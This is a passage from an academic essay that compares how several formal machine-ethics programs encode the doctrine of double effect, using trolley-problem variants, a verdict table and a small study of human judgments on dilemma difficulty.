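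This difference affects one of the flips in the first feature map. HERA's do-no-harm module permitted throwing the switch once the person on the sidetrack would have died anyway. The code-of-conduct rule in the 2017 program also traces actual chains of events, so it would forbid throwing the switch in either case. The flip came from HERA's test for causation, and a do-no-harm principle with a different test might not produce it.

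Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use yet another test for means. They delete from the description every statement that mentions the person or object involved in the harm, and then check whether the good result still follows. On the footbridge, deleting the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means. In the switch case, deleting the person on the sidetrack makes no difference to the rescue. (The printed formula needs a correction, because it keeps the statements that mention the person and discards the rest, which is the opposite of what their explanation describes.)

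A test that deletes the person from the dilemma is less vulnerable to the closeness problem. HERA's verdict on the curved track changed when the modeller recorded the collision and the death as separate events. Deleting the person removes both events, so recording them separately doesn't change the test's result.

But the test also treats some side effects as means. Suppose the switch has power only because an engineer turned it on before walking onto the sidetrack. If we delete the engineer, the switch does not work and the people on the main track die. Her death therefore counts as a means of saving them, even though it does nothing to save them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when the two events involve the same object.

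HERA and the formalization by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord both have a separate condition that the agent must not intend anything bad. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord illustrate it with a minimal pair of self-driving cars. Both cars must hit either a human or a dog, and they have the same options and utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Hitting the dog complies with double effect for the ordinary car but not for the other.

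Neither program by Berreby and colleagues could produce that flip, because in both they use a single rule that equates intending an event with using it as a means. A bystander who diverts the trolley partly out of spite so receives the same verdict as one who regrets the death.

HERA's proportion condition requires an action's good and bad consequences to add up to more than zero. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the total to exceed a chosen positive amount, which they set at 0.5 in their trolley simulations. They give each death a value of −1 and everything else, including survival, a value of 0. For the throw to pass, the modeller must count it as ending the deaths it averts, because otherwise the sum would contain one death and no benefit. HERA needed a similar correction to count the survival of the five.

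The 2015 program forbids an action if it causes a bad event that involves more people than a good one, so equal numbers are acceptable. It compares events in pairs and never adds them up, so it can permit an action that harms more people in total than it helps. If the rules for prevented harms take the same form as the one that Berreby and colleagues print, the program would permit killing two separate groups of three people to save one group of four, because three is less than four in each comparison.

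The 2017 program does use totals, and forbids an action only if the total is negative. However, its printed rules no longer include prevention. In the switch case, the program would count the one person killed but not the five spared, so double effect would forbid throwing the switch. The modeller can fix this by entering the rescue as a separate event.

With that repair, the four versions give the following verdicts on throwing the switch. The published verdicts are HERA's for the baseline, the 2015 program's in the first and fifth rows, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's for a baseline with two people on the main track. The other verdicts are calculated.

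| Case | HERA | Berreby and colleagues, 2015 | Berreby and colleagues, 2017 | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: five on the main track, one on the sidetrack | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| The death stops the trolley | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The bystander also wants the death | forbidden | permissible | permissible | forbidden |
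| One person on each track | forbidden | permissible | permissible | forbidden |
| One on the main track, five on the sidetrack | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The throw is bad in itself | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Turning the death into a means, reversing the numbers, or making the act itself bad flips the verdict in every version. The effects of the other two changes depend on the version. Adding a grudge changes the verdict only if the program has a separate condition for intention. Saving one life by an act that also ends one is forbidden if the good must be greater than the harm, but permissible if it need only be as great.

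That last disagreement comes from the definitions the two programs follow, not from a programming error. Berreby and colleagues' summary of the doctrine requires the good effect to be "at least equivalent to" the bad one, while Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require the benefits to outweigh the harm by a significant amount. A defender of double effect would have to choose between these definitions.

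Even the flip in the verdict when harm becomes a means depends on which doctrine the programmer wants. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discuss Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows an agent to benefit from a harmful means if the agent does not intend the harm. Kamm proposed it to justify actions that most philosophers accept but double effect rules out, such as diverting the trolley onto the curved track.

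Implementing this doctrine would take more than deleting the condition about means from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula. Without that condition, the module would permit the throw on the curved track, but it would also permit the push from the footbridge, because they report that only this condition distinguishes their switch and footbridge scenarios. In their simulation, the agent intends only that the people on the track live. To forbid the push, a triple effect module would need a fuller description of what the agent intends.

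### Is the map about the theory or about the formula?

A sceptic can object that all these results are only about the formulas used to encode the theories. This is clearly right when the programmer enters the answer by hand. Berreby and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier trolley program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, which had one symbol for intentional killing and another for unintentional killing. The programmers assigned the first to the push and the second to the switch, so the change in verdict between the two cases only reflects the labels they chose.

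HERA's deontological module has the same weakness, since its verdict only repeats the label given to the act. Lindner and Möllney concede that moral judgment in general depends on how people conceptualise a situation as well as on their principles. The three encodings of consent support this view, since all were reasonable ways to write the same fact, but each changed the verdicts of different modules.

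Berreby and colleagues say they want to move the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program, and they partly succeed. Their program infers that Gamma's deaths lead to cures, so nobody has to label those deaths as a means. We therefore learn more from the transplant flip than we would from a flip between two labels. But the programmer still decides what the doctor aims at, which treatments fall under the same rule, and whether leaving someone ill is a good result.

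A module can also give the right verdict for a reason that doesn't belong to its theory, and a record of flips may not reveal this. Lindner and Möllney borrow the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital. HERA could generate the explanation that the visit is permissible because visiting is not bad, or because it causes no harm. Both explanations are correct under the formulas, but neither mentions caring about the friend, which is the reason that ought to matter.

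Feature maps are useful because they reveal mistakes that famous dilemmas leave hidden. One small change showed that the Kantian module approves of a treatment when the doctor also wants to kill. Another showed that a drug which kills 49 people and cures nobody can pass the double effect test. An ordinary trolley case shows that the 2017 program does not count preventing deaths in an action's favour. These results matter to anyone relying on such a program, whatever they think of the underlying theories.

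The program cannot detect that a flip is wrong, so finding these mistakes also requires somebody to compare the flips on the map with what defenders of the theory would accept. Writing down the expected flips before running the modules would help, because it is easy to invent a justification for a strange verdict after seeing it. If a flip is unexpected, somebody must then either correct the formula or accept the verdict as a real implication of the theory. That choice is easy for the Kantian module, but a defender of double effect could reasonably make either choice in the case of one life against one.

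The programs use three quite different tests for means, and all of them forbid the throw when the death stops the trolley. The same coding accident is unlikely to produce this result in every version, so the flip is better evidence about double effect than it would be if it appeared only in HERA.

But these programs are not very independent. Their designers began with similar textbook statements of the doctrine, tested their work on trolley cases, and knew the answer that double effect is supposed to give. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also discuss the earlier formalizations by Bentzen and by Berreby and colleagues. A programmer whose module permitted the push would probably have treated this as a bug and fixed it. So the programs agree on the standard cases partly because of how they were built. Unfamiliar cases are a better test, and when the choice is one life against one, the four versions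 split evenly.

### Checking the modules against people's judgments

Another way to test a formal model is to see whether it predicts anything about people. Kuhnert and colleagues tried this with the utilitarian and Pareto principles, reasoning that a dilemma should feel harder when the two conflict.

The principles conflict over doing nothing in the trolley case and in the case of the pregnant woman and her triplets, but they agree about the sinking boat. Kuhnert and colleagues therefore predicted that people would find the boat case easier to decide than the other two, which they would find equally difficult.

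Sixty people recruited online saw the dilemmas in pairs. For each pair, they chose the dilemma that was harder to decide, given that they should aim to save lives.

| Pair | Which dilemma was harder? |
|---|---|
| Pregnancy and trolley | 30 chose the pregnancy, 30 the trolley |
| Pregnancy and boat | 38 chose the pregnancy, 22 the boat |
| Trolley and boat | 44 chose the trolley, 16 the boat |

The choices fit the prediction, but the evidence is fairly weak. Kuhnert and colleagues report both differences involving the boat as statistically significant. However, an exact two-sided test on their counts gives a p-value of about 0.052 for the 38 to 22 split, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 44 to 16 split is much clearer, at about 0.0004. Participants also used a slider to rate how much more difficult their chosen dilemma was, and these ratings did not differ significantly.

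The pregnancy and the trolley may not be equally difficult despite the even split between them, because a study with only 60 participants could easily miss a moderate difference. The three stories also differ in much more than whether two principles conflict. One involves a mother and her unborn children, and another throwing a frightened person into the sea. Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with more balanced materials and a larger sample.

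A minimal pair would be a more direct test. The two principles do conflict in the variant of the boat case where the biggest passenger would survive the sinking. If Kuhnert and colleagues' explanation is right, people should find this version harder than the original, even though the boat, the crew and the way he is thrown overboard are the same. Any difference might still have another cause, because throwing him overboard now kills someone who would otherwise have survived, and many people would object to that without comparing the options as the Pareto principle does.
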